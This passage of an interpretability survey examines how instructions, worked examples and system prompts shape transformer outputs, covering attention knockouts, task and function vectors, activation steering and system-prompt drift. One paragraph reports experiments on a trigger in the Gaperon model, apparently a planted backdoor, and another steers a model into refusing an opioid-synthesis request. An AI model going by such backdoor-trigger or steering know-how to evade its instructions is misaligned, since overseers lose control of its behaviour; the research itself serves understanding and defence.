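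The instruction had opposite effects through two paths. The relay through the image tokens guides the arm to where the object is now, and without it the arm never found the moved object. The direct path mostly guides the arm to where the object used to be, and blocking that path more than doubled the number of correct reaches.

In the original scenes, both paths direct the arm to the same place. The arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct path blocked, and in 213 of 250 episodes in a repeat with the relay blocked. An experimenter who tested only these scenes could conclude that neither path mattered much. When the object is moved, the two paths no longer direct the arm to the same place, so their effects can be told apart.

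Attention from the action tokens to the instruction covers only the direct path, so someone relying on it would have found the habit but missed the part of the instruction's influence that leads to the moved object. Other attention measurements would also have been misleading. The arm usually went somewhere other than the moved object, even though attention from the object's name to that object in the image averaged 6.4 times the level for the image as a whole. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct path, the number of correct reaches more than doubled, but attention from the action tokens to the moved object rose by only 4% in the median episode.

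They then used the two paths to steer the robot. At each step, they ran the model with and without a path to find the path's effect on the predicted movement. If $v$ is the normal prediction, $v_g$ the effect of the relay and $v_d$ that of the direct path, the robot follows

$$\tilde v = v + 5\,v_g - v_d .$$

On ten tasks with moved objects, this raised the share of correct first closes from 22.0% to 52.6% and the share of completed tasks from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. An earlier method, which strengthens the influence of the whole instruction, completed only 16.4% of the tasks with moved objects, presumably because it amplified the habit along with the useful information.

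The relay helps only if it carries the right information. In the older model $\pi_0$, the object's name did not attend to the moved object, and the model made no correct reaches when the direct path was blocked.

### Label words in worked examples

The idea that certain tokens collect information for later use became prominent in 2023 through research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt. A prompt might contain "Review: A waste of time. Sentiment: Negative", a positive example in the same form, and a new review followed by "Sentiment:", where the model has to supply the label. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that "Negative" and "Positive" gather information from the examples in the early layers, and that this information passes to the final position in the later layers.

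In tests on four classification tasks with GPT2-XL and GPT-J, preventing the label words from attending to earlier tokens in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably. Doing so in the last five layers, or isolating random other words instead, had almost no effect. In the deeper layers, the final position's attention to each label word predicted which label the model would choose, with an AUROC of almost 0.8.

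By the time the final position attended to the label words, their positions had already gathered information from the reviews. Attention to the label words is therefore a useful but incomplete explanation here. An analyst who saw the final position attending to "Negative" and not to "A waste of time" might have wrongly concluded that the model used the labels and ignored the reviews.

Wang and colleagues also deleted most of the examples and kept only the stored vectors of the label words and the formatting, such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". GPT-J's accuracy fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%. This is limited evidence for the role of the label words, because the formatting alone may account for much of the accuracy. When they kept the formatting and random words instead of the labels, the best of 20 random choices still reached 52.3%.

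Later work supports that suspicion. In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Inoue and colleagues (2024) compared the vectors at different tokens with those from a separate model built to represent sentences. The vector at the token just before the label, usually the colon in "Sentiment:", captured the meaning of the text better than the vector at the label word did. They suggest that the model gathers information about the text at the colon, copies it to the label word, and retrieves it from there at the final position.

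Attention knockouts on Llama 3 8B only partly supported this chain. With four examples, the model was right 68.6% of the time. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points when label words could not attend to the colons, and by 10.2 points when the final position could not attend to the label words. Removing the examples altogether lowered accuracy by 17.9 points. Label words therefore relay some of the examples' benefit, but some must reach the final position by other routes. One of these routes runs from colon to colon without passing through any label.

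Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, identified what information the label words hold. They tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so that the models could not rely on the labels' meanings. They made pairs of prompts that differed in one respect and copied parts of the model's run on one prompt into its run on the other, rather than blocking attention. They measured the effect as the change in the log of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities, in nats.

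Exchanging the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt reversed the answer. In Qwen3-4B, the label tokens' values in layers 21 to 29 carried 86% of this effect. Replacing one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class shifted the answer by 2.87 nats, of which the label tokens' keys in the same layers carried 2.35. A replacement from the same class shifted it by only 0.08 nats. So a label token's value holds the label, and its key holds the class of the preceding sentence. At the new sentence, heads in the upper layers attend to the labels whose keys match and copy their values.

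The sentence therefore affects the answer by determining where later heads attend, even though its content never reaches the output. Elhage and colleagues distinguished this kind of relay, through keys, from a relay through values. Measured by contribution norm, the label token would account for the whole result and the sentence for none of it.

Gao and Gao also measured how much of the effect passes through the heads that do the matching. When all the information about an example's class came from the altered prompt, the answer shifted by 1.80 nats. Copying only the output of 20 such heads at the final position shifted it by 1.08 nats, or 60% of the full shift. The share was about half in Llama-3.2-3B and essentially all in SmolLM3-3B.

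### The objection that a knockout breaks the model

Knockouts put a model in states it didn't learn to handle in training, such as a label word that can't attend to anything before it, or an instruction cut off from the picture it refers to. A knockout may therefore make the output worse because the blocked path carried something the model needed, or because the model can't process the unfamiliar state. This objection is especially serious for relays, because much of the evidence for them is a drop in performance.

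One of Cho and colleagues' results shows this problem. Blocking attention from the colons in the examples to the texts before them lowered Llama 3 8B's score by 30.6 points, while removing the examples entirely lowered it by 17.9. If the blocking had only removed what the model learned from the texts, the loss should not have exceeded 17.9. The examples must have become harmful, perhaps because they now paired labels with no text. Blocking an equal number of random connections reduced the score by only 1.6 points, so that control did not reveal the problem.

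Random controls can be too mild because they match the number of blocked connections but not the attention those connections carry. Blocking tokens that had 0.4 of a head's attention makes the softmax raise every remaining weight by two-thirds, while blocking control tokens that had 0.02 raises the rest by only 2%. A fairer control would block connections with the same total attention. The format words in *Instruction Anchor* are a better control than random words because they belong to the same instruction and still had no effect when swapped with the source words.

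Testing other abilities helps too, provided that the model scores high enough on them for a drop to be visible. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) silenced single heads in GPT-2 small and compared a copying task, on which the model scored 99.5%, with an arithmetic task, on which it already scored 0% and so could not get worse. The evidence that the chosen heads mattered more than random ones was also weak ($p = 0.078$), and weaker still in a rerun planned in advance ($p = 0.274$).

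Replacing information usually disrupts a model less than removing it. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with random noise, Gaperon produced repeated characters or fragments of code in 6 of the 10 cases they inspected, so they repeated their main tests with common English words such as "the" and "of" in the trigger's place. From layer 7 upwards, the two methods agreed to within about three points. At layer 3, however, restoring the last position recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with common words, so the model may gather information about the trigger in earlier layers than the noise experiments suggest. They did not try a less disruptive alternative to zeroing keys and values, so the finding about layers 0 and 17 has not been checked in this way.

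The replacement has to resemble what the model would normally compute at that point. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that results depend on the replacement value, the measure and the set of texts used for comparison. Gao and Gao kept only 67 named heads active at the final position, along with the late MLPs, and replaced every other head's output with an average. The result depended heavily on which texts they averaged over. With averages over ordinary text, the preference for the right label fell from +1.13 nats to −0.79. Keeping 67 random heads gave −0.83 and keeping none gave −0.82, so the test did not distinguish a good set of heads from a bad one. With averages over prompts that used the same pair of labels, a set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the preference, and random sets did much worse.

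The robot experiments have unusually strong controls. Zhang and colleagues first checked that each block cut off only the path it was meant to. For example, with the relay blocked, reordering the words of the instruction left the keys and values of the image tokens unchanged. Blocking the direct path also raised the number of completed tasks from 15 to 81, which would be unlikely if the block had simply damaged the model.

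They also let the action tokens read a different instruction instead of none. With the real request for alphabet soup, the arm first closed at the soup's training place in 29 of 50 episodes. With a request for another object, it did so in 9, the same as with no instruction. In the orange juice task, a request for another object sent the arm to that object's training place in 16 episodes, while the real request never did, and general damage would not produce such a specific error.

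Even this test mixes two instructions in a way that never occurs in normal use, and patching can sometimes activate a route the model doesn't ordinarily take. But a specific wrong answer is still much better evidence than a drop in accuracy. To apply the same test to *Instruction Anchor*, an experimenter could give the instruction tokens the information they would have taken from a different picture, and leave the real picture visible to the response. If the model then described the other picture, the instruction tokens must carry the picture's content. If it wrote nonsense, the original drop might have come mostly from damage caused by the intervention.

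## Reproducing a prompt's effect without its tokens

An experimenter can also remove the conditioning tokens from a model's input and copy in vectors from a run that included them. If the model still behaves as if the tokens were there, it can produce that behaviour without attending to them.

### Task vectors and function vectors

The best-known early experiments of this kind used worked examples. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model answers "Yellow". *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposed that the early layers compress the examples into one vector, the "task vector", at the last arrow, and that the later layers apply it to "Corn".

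To test this, they gave the model the examples followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and saved the vector at the last arrow after a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with the saved one. The saved vector can't contain anything about "Corn", and the later layers have no examples to attend to. The tests covered 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor vector, they reached only 10% to 20%.

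Hendel and colleagues also left examples of one task in the prompt but inserted the vector of a different task. With examples that turned verbs into the past tense and no inserted vector, the model was right 96% of the time. When they inserted the vector for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time, even though it could still attend to the past-tense examples. For two other pairs of tasks, the model followed the inserted vector in 77% and 78% of cases.

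Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from the outputs of attention heads. They first shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. Then they replaced one head's output at the last position with its average over intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J they kept the ten heads, out of 448, with the largest effect. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs,

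$$v_{\text{task}} = \sum_{j \in \text{top heads}} \bar o_j .$$

They added it at the last position of new prompts, at a layer about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten intact examples.

| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
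|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued the phrase 'The word "x" means', it produced the opposite of the word in 1.5% of cases. Adding the vector for opposites at the last prompt token and every later token raised this to 55.2%.

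The ten heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. A function vector therefore comes from attention in earlier runs, and the experimenters carry it over to a run that has no examples.

### Tasks that one vector cannot convey

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a task vector acts like a single worked example blended from the original examples. On tasks such as forming plurals, Llama-13B scored 85.2% with a task vector alone, compared with 56.2% with one ordinary example and 84.0% with three.

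The theory predicts that task vectors will fail when a task runs in both directions, such as changing capitals to lowercase and lowercase to capitals. In a simplified transformer without the softmax, an example with input vector $x$ and output vector $y$ adds the matrix $y x^\top$ to the model's estimate of the rule. Ten examples add ten such matrices, but one blended example adds only one, whose outputs all lie along a single line. This matrix could turn "a" into "A" and "A" into "a" only if the vectors for both letters lay on that line and were either equal or exactly opposite.

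Llama-7B's results fit the prediction. With ten examples, it switched the case of letters correctly every time. With a task vector, its accuracy was 91% for capitals alone and 99% for small letters alone, but only 55% when the task mixed the two. Most errors were the right letter in the wrong case. The exceptions were copying (98%) and opposites (73%), where the two vectors might be equal or opposite.

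The failure on letters may have a simpler explanation. Each vector comes from a run with a dummy query, which is either a capital or a small letter. If the vector stored only the direction of the case change that the dummy required, it would produce the right answer for about half of the test letters. One could check whether the errors occur mostly when the dummy and the test letter differ in case.

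Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tested Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B on a more varied set of 3,096 tasks. Single vectors worked for one-step changes, such as putting a sentence into the imperative, but often failed on tasks with several parts, such as labelling every word in a sentence with its part of speech. In one test, the language model had to extract a car's colour, city and model name from a description, and Tikhonov and colleagues inserted vectors from each position of a worked answer in turn. In the case they illustrate, a vector inserted just before the city produced the right city only if it came from the same place in the worked answer, and not if it came from just before the colour or the model name. A long answer therefore seems to need a series of vectors, which an ordinary prompt lets the language model compute as it goes.

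### Activation steering

Task vectors belong to a wider family of methods called activation steering, which changes a model's internal vectors while it runs and leaves its weights alone. A common version adds a fixed vector $r$ to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

$$h' = h + c\,r ,$$

where $c$ sets the strength. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes how researchers find $r$. They can subtract the model's vector for one prompt, such as "Hate", from its vector for a contrasting one, such as "Love", or take the difference between averages over many examples of each kind. Unlike a soft prompt, steering adds no new positions for the response to attend to.

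The effect of a real prompt can also be written as an addition. If $A_i$ is the vector at response token $i$ without the prompt and $A_i + \Delta_i$ is the vector with it, adding $\Delta_i$ reproduces the prompt's effect at that point exactly. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) starts from this identity and notes that $\Delta_i$ is a complicated function of the prompt, the model's weights and the text so far. Steering with one fixed vector replaces these varying additions with a single one, so it can go wrong in ways that a prompt would not. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that a steering vector may work on some inputs but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on others.

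### Matching one prompt token in one head

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu ask when steering can make an attention head produce exactly the output it would have produced with a prompt. Suppose the user's question ends with a question mark at position $n$, and the prompter appends one token $p$, "French". Steering leaves out "French" and instead changes the question mark's vector from $h_n$ to $h_n + r$.

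The theorem concerns one head at one later position with vector $h$ and query $q = W_Q h$. It requires a direction $z$ such that

$$W_V z = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad q^\top W_K z \neq 0 .$$

Moving the question mark's vector along $z$ changes how much attention the head gives it but not what the head takes from it. If such a direction exists, then some displacement $r$ gives

$$o_{\text{steer}}(h) = o_{\text{prompt}}(h).$$

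The condition is easy to meet. If the model's vectors have 4,096 numbers and each of a head's value vectors has 128, at least 3,968 independent directions leave the value unchanged, and only one of them has to affect the score.

The proof merges two tokens into one. Let $E_i = \exp(q^\top k_i/\sqrt d)$ be the exponential of token $i$'s score, so that the head's output, before its output matrix, is $\sum_i E_i v_i / \sum_i E_i$. The question mark and "French" add $E_n v_n + E_p v_p$ to the top of this fraction and $E_n + E_p$ to the bottom. A single token adds the same amounts if its exponential is $E_n + E_p$ and its value is the weighted average of the two values. Zhu and Zhu achieve both with

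$$r = \frac{E_p}{E_n+E_p}\,(h_p - h_n) + c\,z .$$

The first term changes the question mark's value to the weighted average. The second term leaves that value unchanged and, with a suitable $c$, raises the exponential to the required total.

Suppose the exponentials are 1 for the question mark, 3 for "French" and 6 for all other tokens together. With the prompt, the attention weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. To give the head the same output without "French" in the context, steering has to raise the question mark's exponential to 4 and replace its value with one quarter of its original value plus three quarters of the value of "French". The question mark then gets a weight of 0.4, and the other tokens keep their combined 0.6.

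This result holds only if everything else stays fixed, including the vectors of the other tokens and the vector $h$ at the position that attends to them. In a working model, a change in one layer alters those vectors in the next, so Zhu and Zhu do not claim that steering matches a prompt throughout the model. Their proof also leaves out normalisation and positional encoding.

Matching every head in a layer is harder still, because they all read the same altered vector. Zhu and Zhu construct two heads where a suitable displacement can match either head alone, but no single displacement can match both. One head takes its scores from the first number in a token's vector and its values from the second, and the other does the reverse, so correcting the value in one head disturbs the score in the other. The layer's combined output can sometimes still match, because errors in different heads may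 cancel when the output matrices combine them.

### Why the match breaks down

The displacement $r$ works for one query, but each response token has its own query. Suppose a later token's query makes the exponentials of the question mark and "French" both 1, while the others still total 6. With the prompt, "French" gets a weight of 1/8, or 0.125. With steering, the question mark's value is still three quarters "French". If steering also still multiplies the question mark's exponential by 4, the question mark gets a weight of 4/10, or 0.4. The head then takes in 0.3 of the value of "French", more than twice as much as with the prompt.

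A prompt token and the token it follows are separate entries, so attention can weigh them differently for each new query, whereas steering blends them in fixed proportions. The match still holds if the query changes only in directions that affect neither the relative weight of the two original tokens nor the extra weight that steering adds. A head with 128-number queries has 126 or 127 such independent directions. For any other change, Zhu and Zhu prove that the error is at most proportional to the query's distance from the set of queries that preserve the match.

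Longer prompts leave fewer safe directions, because the relative weights of more tokens have to stay the same. For a prompt of 20 tokens and one steered token, the theory guarantees that at least 107 of the 128 directions are safe. For a prompt of 127 tokens, it may guarantee none. Even then, the match can be exact for the original query, but it may fail for every other query. Steering more tokens by the same displacement doesn't help, because each steered token adds another constraint.

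Zhu and Zhu tested these predictions on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, an open model, with normalisation and position encoding in place. As they added prompt tokens or steered tokens, the number of safe directions fell and the error in the attention output tended to grow. They also fitted a steering vector to imitate a four-token prompt and then changed the query. The error was very small while the query stayed in the safe set, and rose as the query moved away from it. The results support the account of why matches fail, but Zhu and Zhu measured attention outputs, not the text the model would write.

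### Steering only the start of a response

A prompt acts from the start of the context, while researchers usually steer every token that the model generates. Zhu and Zhu therefore tried what they call Prefix Steering, which steers only the last prompt token and sometimes the first few response tokens. In one example, a user asked for instructions for making a synthetic opioid. When they steered only the last prompt token, OLMo 3 7B began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse.

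Zhu and Zhu compared steering one token, five tokens and the whole response on five tasks, using Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B. Three tasks were to refuse harmful requests, write positively and write politely. The other two were to solve a maths problem and then give the final answer either in a box or in plain text. They also measured how well the steered models answered general knowledge questions or, for the formatting tasks, whether the models solved the maths problems.

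Steering only the first one or five tokens often kept much of the control of steering the whole response, and did less damage to the models' other abilities. Steering throughout sometimes gave stronger control. Gradually weakening the steering, or adjusting it to the model's current state, did not consistently improve on stopping early. The effect of early steering is most striking in the formatting tasks, where the required behaviour comes at the end of a solution, long after the steering has stopped.

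A written system prompt did well for positive writing, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better for refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models tend to put mathematical answers in boxes, which an instruction to use plain text has to overcome. The comparison is somewhat biased towards steering, since they chose among nine layers and several strengths for each model and task but used only one wording of each prompt.

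Stronger steering at one token can partly replace weaker steering at many. If the experimenter would otherwise add $\lambda r$ to every token in a set $S$, the matching strength for a single token $j$ is

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} E_i}{E_j}.$$

If the set contains two tokens and token $j$ gets a quarter of their combined attention, token $j$ needs four times the strength. In OLMo 3 7B, the strength given by the formula brought the attention output closer to that of steering 128 tokens than any other strength tried. The match is approximate because steering also changes the attention weights, which are constant in the formula.

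None of this tests the matching theorem directly, because the behavioural experiments used the difference between average vectors for contrasting examples rather than the displacement from the proof. Zhu and Zhu describe the two as highly correlated in the body of the paper, but in the appendix they report only a partial alignment, for one task in one model.

They also leave open how a brief intervention can affect text hundreds of tokens later. Later tokens may be attending to the steered token's altered keys and values, which stay in the model's cache. Alternatively, the steering may change the first few words, which then influence the rest. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could let the steered model write its opening words, restore the steered token's original keys and values, and let the model continue. If the effect disappeared, it had depended on later tokens attending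 to the altered token. A second run could keep the altered keys and values but replace the opening words with those of an unsteered response.

### The argument from substitution

The later layers of a transformer receive a head's output but not the attention weights that produced it. In the example with the question mark, they receive the same vector whether the head gives 0.3 of its attention to "French" or the context doesn't contain that token. Attention to a conditioning token is therefore one way to produce an output, and the output has the same later effects if it is produced another way.

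The argument is exact only for one head in one layer. Experiments on whole models show that much of the conditioning tokens' effect can be kept after the tokens are removed, but usually not all of it, and mostly on simple tasks. These experiments don't rule out a role for attention, because a steered token may affect the rest of the response through later tokens that attend to it. Attention would then still carry the influence, but from the steered token instead of the conditioning tokens. An attention boost, by contrast, works only when the conditioning tokens are present.

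Reproducing a prompt's effect without its tokens also doesn't show that attention to the prompt does nothing in ordinary use. The model may produce the same effect in one way when the prompt is present and in another when it is absent. To find out what a model normally relies on, researchers have to interfere with the normal process.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the heads that supply function vectors in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified these heads using one set of tasks, then disabled them on other tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt, replacing each head's output with its average over many tasks. Accuracy fell much further than when they disabled the same number of random heads. They also tested induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed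 it. In models with over a billion parameters, disabling these reduced accuracy only slightly more than disabling random heads, as long as the most important function-vector heads stayed intact.

The attention weights also affect what the function vector contains. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the vector from several examples is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors from the individual examples. When some examples are ambiguous, attention shifts towards the more informative ones. When they separated the effect of this shift from that of changes in the examples' values, the shift improved the function vector more consistently.

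So the heads that make the substitute possible also account for much of the model's accuracy when the examples are present. But Yin and Steinhardt disabled the heads' whole outputs, not just their attention to the examples. A more specific test would block only that attention and then add the function vector back. If accuracy collapsed and then recovered, that attention would normally be supplying what the vector supplies. If accuracy recovered only partly, the examples would also be contributing something through those heads that the vector leaves out.

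## System prompts that lose influence as the text grows

Chatbots tend to follow their system prompt less closely as a conversation goes on, which researchers call instruction drift. This happens even though the prompt stays in the context, where every later response token can attend to it. One obvious possible explanation is that each new token takes a share of the attention weights, leaving less for the system prompt.

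### Drift between rounds of dialogue

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, by Kenneth Li, Tianle Liu and colleagues, measured drift in 2024 by letting two copies of a chatbot talk to each other. Each copy had its own system prompt, drawn from a set of 100 that covered, for example, the language or format of the replies or a character to play. After eight rounds, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the message to one copy with a probe question, and scored its new answer with a short program. For the system prompt "Always reply in French", the probe might ask what a tourist does in London, and the score was a language detector's estimate of the probability that the answer was in French.

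In 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, the model followed its own system prompt less as the conversation went on. It also began to follow the other copy's system prompt, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 did better, but its adherence still fell by 10%.

The researchers then recorded the attention mass on the system prompt in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, and plotted it for one head in layer 24. It stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies. If the head had spread its attention evenly over all tokens, a 50-token system prompt followed by messages and replies of 100 tokens each would have seen its mass fall from 0.33 to 0.20 during the first reply, but only from 0.20 to 0.14 before the next. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore rejected the simple account in which the system prompt is just one part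 of a growing text.

Their explanation is geometric. In a simplified transformer without MLPs or normalisation, they proved that the vectors of tokens the model writes stay inside the narrow cone of directions that the system prompt occupies, provided that no head's value and output matrices take a vector out of the cone. A user's message can introduce new directions. However, the theorem limits where the vectors can lie, not how much attention each one gets, so it doesn't predict the stretches where attention stays level. An attention sink among the counted tokens could also keep the total attention level while the words of the instruction received less of it.

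Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only that attention decay and drift occurred together. They also measured the two in different models.

### Split-softmax

If falling attention causes drift, raising it should help. Split-softmax, the method that Li, Liu and colleagues proposed, replaces the system prompt's attention mass $\pi_t$ with $\pi_t^k$ in every head, where $k$ is between 0 and 1:

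$$a'_{ti} = \frac{\pi_t^{k}}{\pi_t}\,a_{ti} \;\;\text{for } i \in P, \qquad a'_{ti} = \frac{1-\pi_t^{k}}{1-\pi_t}\,a_{ti} \;\;\text{for } i \notin P .$$

Like the other boosts, split-softmax keeps the proportions within each group the same, but its effect gets stronger as the mass falls. With $k = 0.8$, a mass of 0.5 rises by 15% to 0.57, while a mass of 0.01 rises by 150% to 0.025.

They compared split-softmax with two alternatives. One repeats the system prompt before the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Since a strong enough intervention can damage a model, they compared the methods at equal drops in MMLU score. In 16-turn conversations with LLaMA2-chat-70B, split-softmax did about as well as repetition for small drops and better for larger ones. Split-softmax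 was strongest in the early rounds, and repetition in the later ones. Guidance helped a lot in the first round and much less after that.

Repeating the system prompt has an advantage late in the text, as one would expect if attention mass mattered, because the extra copies add prompt tokens as the text grows. But each copy is also a recent reminder, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

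### How much newer models drift

*SysBench* (2024) tested 16 models on 500 system prompts, each with five user messages. In conversations where later messages depended on earlier ones, GPT-4o met every constraint in its first reply 84.8% of the time, and in all five replies 33.7% of the time. A gap would appear even without drift, because five successes in a row are rarer than one. Among the conversations with no failure so far, the success rates for the second to fifth replies were 81%, 78%, 82% and 78%, so the rate fell after the first reply and then hardly changed. These rates may understate drift, because conversations without an earlier failure tend to have easier system prompts.

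Longer tests give mixed results. In *SEQUOR* (2026), models followed constraints less well as 50-turn conversations went on, even when they had only one constraint, set in the first turn. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level it reached. *IHBench* (2026), which tests voice assistants, found that 24 of 26 configurations completed tasks less often later in a conversation. The two exceptions were GPT Realtime 1.5 and GPT Realtime 2.

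*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) found almost no drift on average in seven recent models. The models both did what the user asked and kept to an earlier rule in 90.9% of cases at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, falling from 64% to 54%, but even that drop is uncertain because each model had only 25 cases at each turn tested.

For every failure, Zhu and Yuan copied the conversation up to that point and asked the model to state the rule, which it did in 70 of 79 cases. In a longer test of six models, all could still state rules involving numbers after 50 turns, but they obeyed them only 79% of the time. All five failures there involved counting something within the reply, so the models may have had trouble carrying out the rule, rather than the rule losing influence.

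A model that can state a rule still has access to it, but low attention could still cause the failure. A question about the rule produces queries suited to finding it, while an ordinary request may not. Checking this would require comparing attention to the rule in the two copies of the conversation.

*SysBench* measured attention in three open models. The system prompt's average share fell from turn to turn, and the paper reports a strong correlation between that share and how well models follow the prompt. Part of the evidence is a comparison of two models. Llama 3.1 8B gave the system prompt less attention than GLM-4-9B in the first three turns and more in the last two. In conversations whose messages depend on earlier ones, Llama was also worse at first, and better later, at having followed the system prompt in every turn so far. But in conversations with independent messages, Llama was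 already ahead at turn 1. The averages also cover all heads and layers, so they include attention sinks.

Drift can occur even when there are no conditioning tokens to attend to. *DIAL* (2026) steers a model's internal vectors at every token instead of giving it an instruction. Over turns 2 to 10 of a conversation, the steered model scored 0.65 points lower than on the same requests asked alone. A version trained on long contexts scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, compared with 0.75 at turn 10 for the original model. A shrinking share of attention to an instruction can't explain this drift. It probably comes from too little training on long conversations, which may also contribute to drift when a model is given an instruction.

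### Two prompts and the same text

As a conversation grows, the system prompt gets further away and the text after it changes too. Xiang separated these in October 2026 by giving a model two different prompts and then the same human-written text. One pair of prompts, for example, differed only in whether it was raining or snowing in Paris. The prompt offset is the distance between the model's vectors in the two runs,

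$$\delta_\ell(t) = \lVert h_\ell(x' \circ c,\, t) - h_\ell(x \circ c,\, t) \rVert ,$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the prompts, $c$ is the shared text, $\ell$ is the layer and $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt. Because the text after the prompt is identical, any difference must come from the prompts. If the offset shrinks to nothing, the model's internal state no longer depends on which of the two it was given.

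Dilution is the simplest reason the attention on a system prompt can shrink. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens in its context, a prompt of $m$ tokens has an attention mass of $m/(m+t)$ after $t$ further tokens. A 30-token prompt gets half the attention after 30 further tokens and 3% after 970.

Real heads don't attend evenly, but the softmax still limits how much they can favour the prompt. If the highest and lowest scores at a position differ by $\Delta$, no token can get more than $e^{\Delta}$ times an equal share. Therefore

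$$\pi_t \le \frac{m\,e^{\Delta}}{m+t}.$$

In a model where $\Delta$ has a fixed upper limit, the prompt's attention mass must eventually fall towards zero, however the heads were trained.

### A bound on what the prompt can still do

Dilution weakens the direct path. The relay path might preserve the prompt's influence, since later tokens also carry information about the prompt and their number keeps growing. Xiang bounds both together, layer by layer:

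$$\delta_\ell(t) \le K_1\,\delta_{\ell-1}(t) + \frac{K_2}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\delta_{\ell-1}(j) + \frac{K_3\,m}{t}.$$

The constants $K_1$, $K_2$ and $K_3$ depend on the model's weights. The $K_1$ term is the offset the position had in the layer below. The $K_2$ term is the relay, an average over the tokens since the prompt, and the $K_3$ term is direct attention to the prompt.

In the first layer only the direct term exists, so the offset there is at most proportional to $1/t$. The second layer averages those offsets. The average of $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13$ and so on up to $\tfrac{1}{1000}$ is about 0.0075, or 7.5 times the last value, because the early tokens raise it. Relaying therefore slows the decay, but only by a factor that grows like the logarithm of $t$, and each further layer can add one more such factor. For a model with $L$ layers, the result is

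$$\delta_L(t) \le C\,\frac{m\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}.$$

The theorem assumes softmax attention over the whole text, so it does not cover sliding-window layers. It also assumes that the model normalises the input to each block, as most current models do. This normalisation keeps the attention scores within fixed limits. Finally, the theorem assumes that the vectors entering normalisation never get too close to zero, which Xiang checked on texts of up to 1,024 tokens but did not prove.

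The bound is too loose to be informative about a trained model at any length that anyone has measured. Even if $C$ were 1, a 12-layer model with a 30-token prompt would have a bound of more than three trillion after 1,000 tokens. Xiang estimates that the bound becomes informative only when $t$ is much larger than $m e^{\Delta}$. In layers 1 to 3 of the trained Pythia-160m, a small open model, $\Delta$ was typically 17 or 18, which makes $m e^{\Delta}$ at least 700 million tokens, while the model's context holds only 2,048. The theorem establishes that the influence must eventually fade in such a model, but it does not predict drift in any real conversation.

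A simpler model gives usable numbers. It assumes uniform attention and multiplies the offset by a fixed gain $g_\ell$ in each layer, so that

$$\delta_\ell(t) = \delta_{\ell-1}(t) + \frac{g_\ell}{m+t}\Bigl(m + \sum_{j=1}^{t}\delta_{\ell-1}(j)\Bigr).$$

Fitting this to an untrained version of Pythia-1b gave gains of 0.66 in the first two layers. With those gains and a 30-token prompt, the offset in layer 2 after 970 tokens is 0.085 times the difference at the prompt, compared with 0.040 times without the relay. The fit reproduced the decay in all 15 layers tested, though less exactly in the deeper ones. It failed in the first layers of an untrained Qwen2.5 model, perhaps because an MLP there acts on the attention output immediately.

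### How fast trained models forget

Xiang measured the offset over 400 pairs of prompts, each followed by eight passages from Wikipedia. The pairs were sentences differing in one word, paraphrases, translations between English and French, or unrelated sentences. The offset fell roughly as a power law in the distance $t$, $\delta \propto t^{-\alpha}$. Pure dilution would give $\alpha = 1$ at long distances, which means the offset would halve each time the distance doubled.

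| Model | $\alpha$ untrained, first → last layer | $\alpha$ trained, first → last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 → 0.36 | 0.97 → 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 → 0.33 | 0.87 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 → 0.18 | 0.74 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | not measured | 0.95 → 0.55 |

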